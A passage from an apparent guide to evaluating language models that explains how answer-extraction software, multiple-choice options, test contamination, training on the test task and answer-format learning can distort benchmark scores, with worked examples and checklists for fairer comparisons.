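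These percentages don't predict errors on a benchmark, because real models rarely write some of the forms that Xin tested. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because each checker is scored only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to handle. But a score reported as "graded with Math-Verify" is clearly incomplete without the setting used.

The three-stage check had two other faults. It crashed on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and returned no verdict, though it accepted every one it did judge. It also accepted wrong answers when the numbers were large, because the software allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more, so a benchmark of small integers would not reveal this fault.

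### When software finds an answer the model never gave

Making extraction more permissive recovers correct answers, but it can also invent them. Zouak and colleagues gave their models 347 true theorems and asked whether each was true. When their original software found no answer in an expected form, it used the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text. They later replaced this with a strict rule that required the model to commit to an answer, and published both sets of results:

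| Model | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 27% | 86% |
| After fine-tuning on counterexamples | 0% | 0% |
| After reinforcement learning with a simple pass-or-fail reward | 65% | 69% |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score well above its starting point under the strict rule but lowered it under the permissive one. The original model reasoned at length and often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict, so under the permissive rule the software took a "true" from the middle of its reasoning as the answer. With a more direct prompt, the original model gave no verdict on 62% of the theorems and scored 36% under the strict rule and 71% under the permissive one.

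Every theorem in the set was true, so any stray "true" counted as a correct answer. Including an equal number of false theorems would probably have exposed the fault. The strict score is also flawed, because it partly measures whether the model can finish within the output limit. The researchers would have needed to give the original model more tokens to find out what it could do.

Default values can have a similar effect. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues tested models on spotting money laundering, and their scorer counted a missing prediction as "benign". One model returned no response for 38.7% of cases in one run, mostly because the input was too long for its settings. Two thirds of the selected cases were benign, so a system that returned nothing would be 67% accurate. The researchers mainly reported F1, which combines precision and recall on the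 illicit cases, and that system would score zero on it.

Other checks test for signs of a good answer instead of the answer itself. Nitarach and colleagues searched 1,000 outputs for words that a sound analysis should contain, such as features of the transactions and names of money-laundering patterns. Of the outputs with a correct verdict, 84.5% passed, but so did 56.2% of those with a wrong one. Passing was therefore only weak evidence of a correct verdict, since 57% of the outputs that passed had one, compared with 47% of the whole sample.

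### Answering from the options alone

Multiple choice avoids most of these difficulties, because the software only has to find a letter. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, used a few simple patterns to extract letters from 345,600 written answers in six languages. The software could not read 1.5% of them. In a sample checked by a human reviewer, the software and the reviewer identified the same option 98.1% of the time. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers settled the extraction rules after seeing the reviews.

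However, the options themselves give away information. Someone who writes a multiple-choice question has one correct answer and must invent several wrong ones, often by changing parts of the right one. Consider these options, without a question:

- a drop in blood sugar
- a rise in blood sugar
- a drop in blood pressure
- a drop in heart rate

The first option has the most in common with the others, so it is a good guess. In other tests, the correct answer is the odd one out, or differs in length or style.

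Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training set or, if there was none, on half of the test set, and scored it on items not used in training.

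| Test | Accuracy without the question | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four, which should make guessing harder. But a language model wrote many of the extra wrong options, and they seem easier to tell from the right one. Attempts to repair tests haven't always worked either. The same method reached 87% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag.

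These results show that shortcuts exist, but models may not normally use them. Without the fine-tuning, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may just answer it. So it would be wrong to subtract 41 points from every MMLU-Pro score. A high score could still come partly from telling options apart, but readers can't tell how much from the score alone.

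### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options and grading what the model writes:

1. Select questions that make sense without their options and have only one correct answer.
2. Give the model the question alone and let it respond freely.
3. Give a second model, the matcher, the question, the response and the reference answer. Ask whether the response means the same as the reference.
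4. Report the share of responses that match.

Matching an answer to a reference is much easier than judging it without one, because the matcher doesn't have to work out the answer. The researchers measured how closely several methods agreed with Math-Verify's verdicts on a 7-billion-parameter model's written answers to the hardest MATH problems. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

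| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek v3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In about 85% of the errors under multiple choice, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer unaided. Average accuracy can hide differences between scoring methods. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model got right.

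The comparison somewhat favours matching. The matcher and Math-Verify grade the same text, whereas multiple choice makes the model answer again under different conditions, so even a flawless multiple-choice test would not reach a π of 1. On MATH, the ground truth comes from a rule-based checker, which has the faults described above.

Evidence from human graders is therefore more useful. Chandak and colleagues graded 800 responses from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, spending more than a minute on each. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that two annotators thought were specific enough and had a unique answer. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Multiple choice and judging without a reference answer agreed clearly less well with human graders.

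The change of format also altered the rankings of 17 models. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B dropped considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, and Llama-4 Scout dropped in the GPQA-Diamond ranking. Several commercial chat models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, rose, perhaps because their developers had trained them mainly to answer open questions. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model got 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rankings no longer matter much, but a buyer who wanted a model for open questions could have chosen the wrong one.

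Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice in this study. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options, because they often solved the problem first and then, if no option agreed with their result, tried again or checked the options one by one. Running the matcher added little to the cost. The larger drawback is that removing questions that depended on their options or had several correct answers cut the datasets by more than half and left a higher proportion of science and technical subjects. The matched score therefore comes from a narrower test as well as a different format.

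### How far to trust the matcher

The score now depends on a second model, and changing that model could change the results. Chandak and colleagues found that rankings stayed almost the same with three different matchers, but they did not test responses designed to fool the matchers, such as vague answers or several answers at once. Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model checkers tend to accept too many wrong ones. In one study they cite, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

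Yeom and colleagues first graded multiple-choice answers with a 14-billion-parameter judge that had the reference answer. On a sample reviewed by people, the judge marked 66.0% of the answers as correct, while the reviewers marked 37.9%. The reviewers also failed correct choices with bad explanations, but simply comparing the chosen letter with the correct one still gave only about 52%. The judge's errors were also uneven across languages, which hid most of the gap between English and Hindi. Models were 20 percentage points more accurate in English when the letters were compared, but only 4 points more accurate under the judge's labels.

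A compromise is to check answers with rules first and send only the rejected ones to a model. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. It also takes less computing than having the model check every answer, but it can't correct an answer that the rules wrongly accepted, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

Multiple choice still suits base models that can't yet write usable answers, and questions such as "Which of these is the best treatment?", where the task is to compare the options. It also works for checking whether a change has damaged a model, as long as the format stays fixed. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple choice alongside matching, because persuasive or vague text can't affect a score based only on comparing letters. If a model does well only when another model grades it, someone should read its answers.

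### Checking the parser before trusting the score

An evaluator can find most of these faults in an afternoon, without any special tools, by working through the following steps:

1. Save the full response, the extracted answer, the verdict and the reason the model stopped. Without these, nobody can tell a wrong answer from a lost one.
2. Test the checker on known cases. It should accept each key compared with itself, and the same key with a full stop, a line break or an expected unit after it. It should reject an answer that is off by one, an empty response and a response cut off halfway.
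3. Read failures by hand, perhaps 100 for each model, and sort them into wrong answers, extraction errors, unfinished responses and faulty keys. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen failures are really correct, the 95% range for all failures is roughly 4% to 16%. Read some accepted answers as well, because permissive rules make their mistakes there.
4. Report the rate of unreadable answers for each model, with separate figures for missing answers, responses that hit the output limit and crashes of the checker. If one model leads by 4 points and its rival has 6 points more unreadable answers, format could explain the whole lead. Yeom and colleagues found that two thirds of one model's responses ended in unfinished reasoning under a limit of 256 tokens, so they turned its reasoning mode off and generated them again.
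5. Give both strict and lenient accuracy. Strict accuracy counts only answers in the required format, and lenient accuracy counts a correct answer in any readable form. Lenient grading should still require a final answer, which the "last number" and "last true or false" rules don't. A large gap between the two suggests that a model has trouble with the format, and a gap that shrinks during training suggests that it is learning the format.
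6. Change the format and run the test again. Ask for a line beginning "Answer:" in place of a box, reorder the options or remove them, and raise the output limit. If the ranking changes, any claim about which model is better should name the format.
7. Publish the checker's name, version and settings, and for a matcher also the model and the full prompt.

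## Telling greater ability from better preparation for the test

Suppose a model's score on a maths test rises from 40% to 60% after further training, and its developers conclude that it reasons better. Three other causes could produce the same rise:

- Contamination: the training data included some of the test's own questions, so the model may remember the answers.
- Training on the test task: the training data included a lot of material of the same kind as the test, such as similar word problems, but none of its actual questions.
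- Learning the answer format: the model solves the same problems as before but now writes its answers where the grading software finds them.

A contaminated score gives little evidence of how a model will do on new questions. A model that has trained on the test task will do better on new questions of that kind, though perhaps on nothing else. A gain from learning the test's answer format helps anyone whose software needs that format, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

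### Looking for contamination

The most direct check is an overlap search, in which software takes short runs of words from each test question, say 13 at a time, and looks for them in the training data. The developer can then delete the matching documents, or report scores separately for questions with and without a match. The search misses translations and paraphrases, and it flags harmless matches, such as a famous passage quoted in a question. Outsiders usually can't run the search. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that outsiders have no access to the training data and that developers publish no overlap statistics for most models.

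Outside evaluators can check for memorisation by rewriting the questions. If a test asks for the price of an 80-euro jacket after a 15% discount, the evaluator might ask about a 120-euro coat at 35% off. A model that has only memorised "68" will get the new question wrong. A drop in the score suggests memorisation only if the new questions are no harder, which the evaluator can check with models that never saw the originals. This method doesn't detect training on the test task, because a model that has practised thousands of discount problems will solve both versions.

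Newly written tests protect better against contamination if their questions appeared after the model's training data was collected. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) used such questions to evaluate a method that picks practice problems similar to a given test and trains the model on them by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's score on LiveCodeBench programming tasks released since February 2025 rose from 20.6% to 27.3%. Leaked solutions are an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the pool of practice problems included all the earlier LiveCodeBench tasks. The model had therefore practised on this kind of task, and we can't tell from new questions how much that practice contributed.

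The team also found that a widely used evaluation package had leaked the hidden test cases for two other programming tests by putting them into the prompt as "examples". No search of training data would have caught this. A strong model could pass by handling each case separately, without solving the general problem. The team removed the examples from the prompts.

### Older and newer models after the same preparation

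Training on the test task is harder to detect than contamination, and developers often do it openly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) and don't regard the practice as cheating. The developers of Qwen and of an earlier OLMo model included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering.

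Choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores has a similar result, so the Olmo 3 team's search for the best data mix is a mild case. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which turns each benchmark example into a short document containing the question and answer, then scores pretraining documents by their similarity to these examples. The training data doesn't need to include the test questions themselves.

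Training can prepare agents for a test in the same way. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 recorded attempts at synthetic command-line tasks, after removing overlaps with benchmarks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose by about 14 points. It also gained 11 to 12 points on two benchmarks of other practical work, so the training probably taught it skills that apply beyond Terminal-Bench.

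Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out to measure how much this preparation affects comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They then fitted the formula

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where A is accuracy, r is the chance score and C is the compute used in pretraining. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches the threshold c and then rises at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

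The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups was then small and not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the idea that preparation caused the original gap. In one, the researchers fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. This created a gap much like the one between newer and older models, and the new gap disappeared when they then fine-tuned both groups.

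The other experiment changed the question format. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag under cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of full answers. When the same questions came with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Their MMLU lead disappeared under cloze scoring. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models' advantage probably came mostly from being better at answering lettered questions.

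The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because no equivalent test removes the effect of format. Training on 600,000 maths examples surely teaches a model some mathematics as well as familiarity with the test. Newer models may therefore have started out better at maths, and the fine-tuning may have let the older ones catch up.

Equal preparation moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the rankings of 56 models on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, with maximum shifts of 21 and 16. Qwen 1.5 had looked much better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but after fine-tuning all three families scored about as well as their compute would predict. The improvement since November 2023 in the best score available for a given amount of compute was also only a sixth as large as it had appeared before fine-tuning.

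That measure leaves out one real advance. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute, and it is much cheaper to run because it has 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

The same fine-tuning also shifted emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability above a certain scale, to smaller models. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at around 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining, roughly the scale of a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. At least part of the sudden jump therefore came from models learning to handle the test's format.

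### Measuring potential instead of the released model

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

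Greater agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and if fine-tuning removes most other differences, every benchmark may rank models mainly by size and compute. A single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, which is consistent with this explanation. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Only two of the 24 benchmarks require a written answer.

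A more practical objection is that train-before-test measures a model's potential rather than its performance as released. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents wants to know the model's potential. Someone using a chat window won't fine-tune the model, so one that can already do the task really is better for them. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend the method as a complement to direct testing.

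Giving every model the same tuning before the test could also reduce the incentive to train for leaderboards. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. With the same tuning, under mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it the benchmark ranks models by their underlying quality.

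But suitable training data can be hard to find, and the choice of data affects the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. The paper proposes an alternative that needs no training set. The model first does reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each test question many times, and training rewards answers that match the majority.

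Training on the test questions could lead to overfitting, even without the answers. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

They then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. Once all the models had the same preparation for the test, the gap almost disappeared, but DeepSeek's R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead.

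Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains may reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. But their remedy is reinforcement learning on maths problems, so it may have given the base model the same real improvement that the other versions already had. The result shows only that the base model can catch up with little supervision.

### Weak baselines and random rewards

Reinforcement learning is especially likely to produce format gains, because the program that gives the reward usually counts a correct answer only if it can find that answer in the output. A starting model that hasn't learned the format can therefore look much weaker than it is. In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below the official figure or the one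 from a standardised evaluation such as *A Sober Look*. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did under proper testing. Likely causes of the low starting scores include unsuitable prompts and answer extraction, the wrong sampling temperature and shorter output limits.

Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-running the models. Some of the official baselines used solved examples in the prompt, while the trained models had none. The researchers acknowledge that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few solved examples do.

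Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, report how much such examples can do:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Starting model, solved examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

Giving the starting model examples, without training it, raised its GSM8K score almost as much as training did. On the harder MATH-500, examples gave about a third of the gain from training. A developer who never tested the starting model with examples would have greatly overstated how much training helped on GSM8K.

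The most surprising of the seven papers was *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones. According to the passage that Chandak and colleagues quote, the gains on MATH-500 were:

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 26.5 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.6 |
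| Correct answers, with one training example | 24.4 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| Using the required format | 16.4 |

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned mathematics from it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues offer one explanation. They tested GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards, on a simple problem with two equally good actions. GRPO favoured whichever action the model was already more likely to take. Random rewards can therefore strengthen a model's existing tendencies, and its score may rise if those include a useful way of solving maths problems.

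This would also explain why the same rewards often failed with Llama 3 and OLMo 2. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several such surprising claims on different models and tasks. Many held only where the starting model could already solve the task given enough attempts. On harder tasks, the shortcuts taught the model little, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked.

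The random-reward result therefore shows that a gain on Qwen maths models is weak evidence for a new training method unless the developer also reports a random-reward run. If random rewards raise the score by 21 points and the new method raises it by 29, only about 8 points can be due to the information in the new reward. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is useless.

### The same answers in a new place

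Developers often cite higher scores outside mathematics as evidence that maths training improved a model's general reasoning. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, October 2026) measured how much of the increase in scores could come from answer format. In one example, a base model ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the version trained by reinforcement learning put the letter B in a LaTeX box. Both answers were right, but grading software that accepted only boxed answers marked the base model wrong.

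Lyu scored the same saved responses twice, once with an extractor copied from public code and once with a fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. The calculation is:

- reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, using the public extractor
- fixed gain = the same difference, using the fixed extractor
- format gain = reported gain − fixed gain
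- format share = format gain / reported gain.

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with one public extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the 30.6.

The full study used seven pairs of base and trained models, two prompts and up to 500 questions per benchmark. The main result covers MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Lyu included a comparison only if the public extractor showed a clear gain. The fixed extractor also had to find an answer in at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates for the two models. This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all from the SimpleRL project. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain (95% range 77% to 87%).

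The reason is that the trained models boxed their answers more often. Among responses with a readable answer, 58% of the trained models' contained a box, compared with 27% of the base models'. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed nearly every answer, and there was almost no gain from format with the extractors that read boxes. The 82% therefore doesn't apply to the models' scores on the mathematics they trained for.

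Because Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, it could have biased the result. As a check, two language models each read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. No person read the responses. This check gave a format share of 77%. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowered the share to 75%.

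The measured gain depended heavily on the choice of public extractor. On the ARC-Challenge responses in the example, the two extractors that read only boxed answers gave a gain of 30.6 points. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text, gave a gain of 1.0, and another, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", gave a loss of 1.8. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor also found answers that the fixed extractor had missed, so even 9.8 points overstates the improvement in this case. Across all combinations of models, benchmark and prompt, the median gap between the highest and lowest gains was 15 points.

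The 82% should not be subtracted from published results, because most of it comes from box-reading extractors that their own developers don't use on these benchmarks. SimpleRL's developers used a script built on the Qwen2.5-Math code. The format share for that code was 56% in Lyu's comparisons, but Lyu did not reproduce the SimpleRL evaluation.

The result also did not hold for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a different recipe, where the format share was 2.1%, with a wide range of −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed its answers when asked, and the trained model rarely did so without being asked. With only one such pair, the difference could be due to size, recipe or base model. Before running the test, Lyu had committed to treating a share below 40% as evidence that the main finding applies only to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

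### Format first, then some better reasoning

Du and colleagues tracked a similar effect while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on maths. They recorded strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and the share of responses with a valid answer wrapper (a box or a pair of answer tags).

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Valid wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
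| After 600 steps | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, while lenient accuracy rose by about 3 points, well within its margin of error. Strict accuracy was close to lenient accuracy multiplied by the wrapper rate, as one would expect if using the wrapper was largely unrelated to answering correctly.

The researchers also found internal features that became more active during training. Most of these responded to formatting, such as line breaks and LaTeX markers. When they strengthened these features in the starting model, without further training, strict accuracy rose to 19.2% and the wrapper rate to 60.0%, about the same as after reinforcement learning.

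Longer training raised scores more. The early plateau had come from a shrinking learning rate, so the team continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to the same 40.8%. About 11 points of the 36-point strict gain came from better answers and 25 from better formatting. The 11 points are promising but uncertain, because lenient scores in the shorter run had 95% ranges of about plus or minus 8 points. The lenient rule is also loose enough to fall back on the last number in the response.

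Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, provides broader evidence of real gains from 20 released models that already reasoned at length before reinforcement learning. Yang separates finishing (giving an answer before the token limit) from reliability (being right once finished). Suppose a model finishes 60% of problems and is right on 70% of those, so it scores 42%. After training it finishes 90% and is right on 72%, so it scores 64.8%. The gain divides as follows:

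- finishing: (90% − 60%) × 0.72 = 21.6 points
- reliability: 60% × (0.72 − 0.70) = 1.2 points.

Yang found that finishing answers within the token limit accounted for 82% of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, so the 22.8-point gain may not mean the model had become much better at solving problems. On problems that the trained models were more likely than their starting models to solve within 4,000 tokens, the trained models averaged 68% at that limit. The starting models scored 44% at that limit but 80% with 64,000 tokens.

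When Yang instead used the limit from each model's own training, most starting models had enough room to finish, and the results on physics problems were:

| Group | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 models whose starting versions often ran out of tokens | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 16 other models | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |

Reliability rose in all 16 of the other models, although nearly every training recipe with a disclosed data mix contained little physics. On recent competition maths, reliability rose by about 8 points where the starting model finished at least 90% of the time. Some of these gains may still come from the format of the answers. In 12 of 40 sampled physics problems where the trained model did better, the two solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the software graded it.

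Yang also looked for problems that the trained model could solve but the starting model could not, even in eight finished attempts. After subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, these added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. So these models mostly became better at using methods they already had. That helps someone who asks each question once, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to solve new kinds of problem.

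### A lower bound on the improvement

An evaluator can sometimes show that an improvement goes beyond format without regrading any responses. Hübotter and colleagues derive a bound from two figures, the accuracy and the share of well-formed responses, meaning those from which the software can extract an answer. A response counts as accurate only if it is both well-formed and correct:

P(accurate) = P(well-formed) × P(correct | well-formed)

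Here, "correct" refers to the model's reasoning, whether or not the software can read the answer. Dividing by P(well-formed) gives

P(correct | well-formed) = P(accurate) / P(well-formed).

The bound assumes that well-formed responses are at least as likely to be correct as responses in general, or P(correct | well-formed) ≥ P(correct). Under that assumption,

P(correct) ≤ P(accurate) / P(well-formed).

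P(correct) also can't be lower than P(accurate), because every accurate response is correct. To find the smallest possible improvement, the evaluator takes the highest possible value before training and the lowest possible value after it:

improvement ≥ P(accurate after) − P(accurate before) / P(well-formed before).

Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 55% while well-formed responses rise from 60% to 99%. If the unreadable responses before training were correct as often as the well-formed ones, the model was correct on 30/60, or 50%, of the questions. Afterwards it was correct on at least 55%, so the guaranteed gain is 5 points, not 25. The gain could be as large as about 26 points if none of the unreadable responses was correct before training and all of them were afterwards.

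Even the 5-point bound holds only if the percentages are exact. If they came from 500 questions, the bound's standard error would be about 3.6 points without pairing, so its 95% range would run from about −2 to 12 points.

The assumption is reasonable when most unreadable responses broke off at the token limit. It can fail if a model puts quick guesses in a box but writes its careful solutions in prose. Suppose that, before training, 60 of 100 responses had a boxed answer, 30 of those were correct, and 28 of the other 40 responses were also correct. The model was therefore correct 58% of the time before training, so a score of 55% afterward would probably mean it had got worse. Reading a sample of the unreadable responses would show whether this had happened.

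Extraction also has to be strict. If the software picked up stray numbers and counted 90% of the original responses as well-formed, with accuracy still at 30%, the formula would give a false guarantee of about 22 points. The bound is uninformative when very few responses are well-formed. It comes to about −37 points for the first 600 steps in the study by Du and colleagues, so the evaluator needs lenient grading instead.

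Hübotter and colleagues report that their own method produced a substantial improvement even by this measure. But their models had practised on problems chosen for their similarity to the test, and they did much worse on unrelated tests than models trained for those tests. The bound removes only the effect of format, so it can't separate such preparation from a broader gain in ability.

### Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

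A developer who wants to claim that training improved a model's reasoning can rule out most of these explanations as follows:

1. Give the starting model its best reasonable chance. Use the recommended prompt and sampling settings, try solved examples, and compare the result with the official score. If it is far lower, find out why before training anything.
2. Use the same questions and the same output limit for both models, with enough repeats to measure the noise. As Yang recommends, set the limit no lower than the one used in training, and report how often each model finishes.
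3. Score the saved responses with two extractors, at least one of which reads answers in ordinary text as well as in boxes, and report how often each finds an answer in the starting model's responses.
4. Calculate the lower bound if most responses are well-formed, and read some of the unreadable ones to check its assumption.
5. Run controls with a random reward and a format-only reward, and repeat the experiment on a model from another family.
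6. Search all the training data for the test questions, including the problems used in reinforcement learning, and add questions written after the data was collected.
7. Test the claimed ability with a different kind of task. If a model improves on new competition problems but not on, say, finding errors in proofs, the developer should claim only the improvement on competition problems.
8. If the claim is about potential, give both models the same task-specific training before the test, and report the scores of the untouched models as well.

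## Grading open-ended answers with people and model judges

Two good letters of complaint may share hardly a sentence, so no answer key can cover every good answer. People or other models (model judges) have to grade such answers, and evaluators ask for their verdicts in three main forms.

- **Pairwise preference.** The grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. AlpacaEval 2.0 does this for 805 instructions, always against the same reference model. The verdict doesn't show whether either answer is any good.
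- **Rating scale.** The grader gives a single answer a number. MT-Bench uses 1 to 10. One grader's 7 may be another's 5.
- **Rubric.** The grader checks the answer against written criteria. For the letter these might be that it gives the order number, asks for a refund and invents no facts. A rubric shows where an answer lost points, but it misses any fault that its writer did not foresee.

### From votes to a ranking

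The best-known pairwise test is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it met. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a rating R, such that

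P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If model A has 1250 points and model B has 1200, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 57%, of the votes that aren't ties. Only the gap between ratings matters, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Software picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena first used Elo, which has the same formula but adjusts the ratings after every vote. Elo ratings therefore depend on the order of the votes, which is why Arena changed methods, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026).

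The formula makes the strong assumption that a single number can describe how good each model is. If model A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. That prediction could be badly wrong if A is good at code and C is good at poetry.

### What voters reward besides content

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes comparing 116 models on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They added differences in presentation between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. Between equal models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54%. The increase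 in odds fell to 11% after also controlling for length and language. Longer answers and answers with more varied vocabulary also won more often. The first answer won 49.9% of the time, so position made no difference.

Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. The adjustment may remove real differences in quality, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold text may help the reader. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence from outside benchmarks that the adjusted ranking measured capability better than the original, and they recommend publishing both.

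### The "Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

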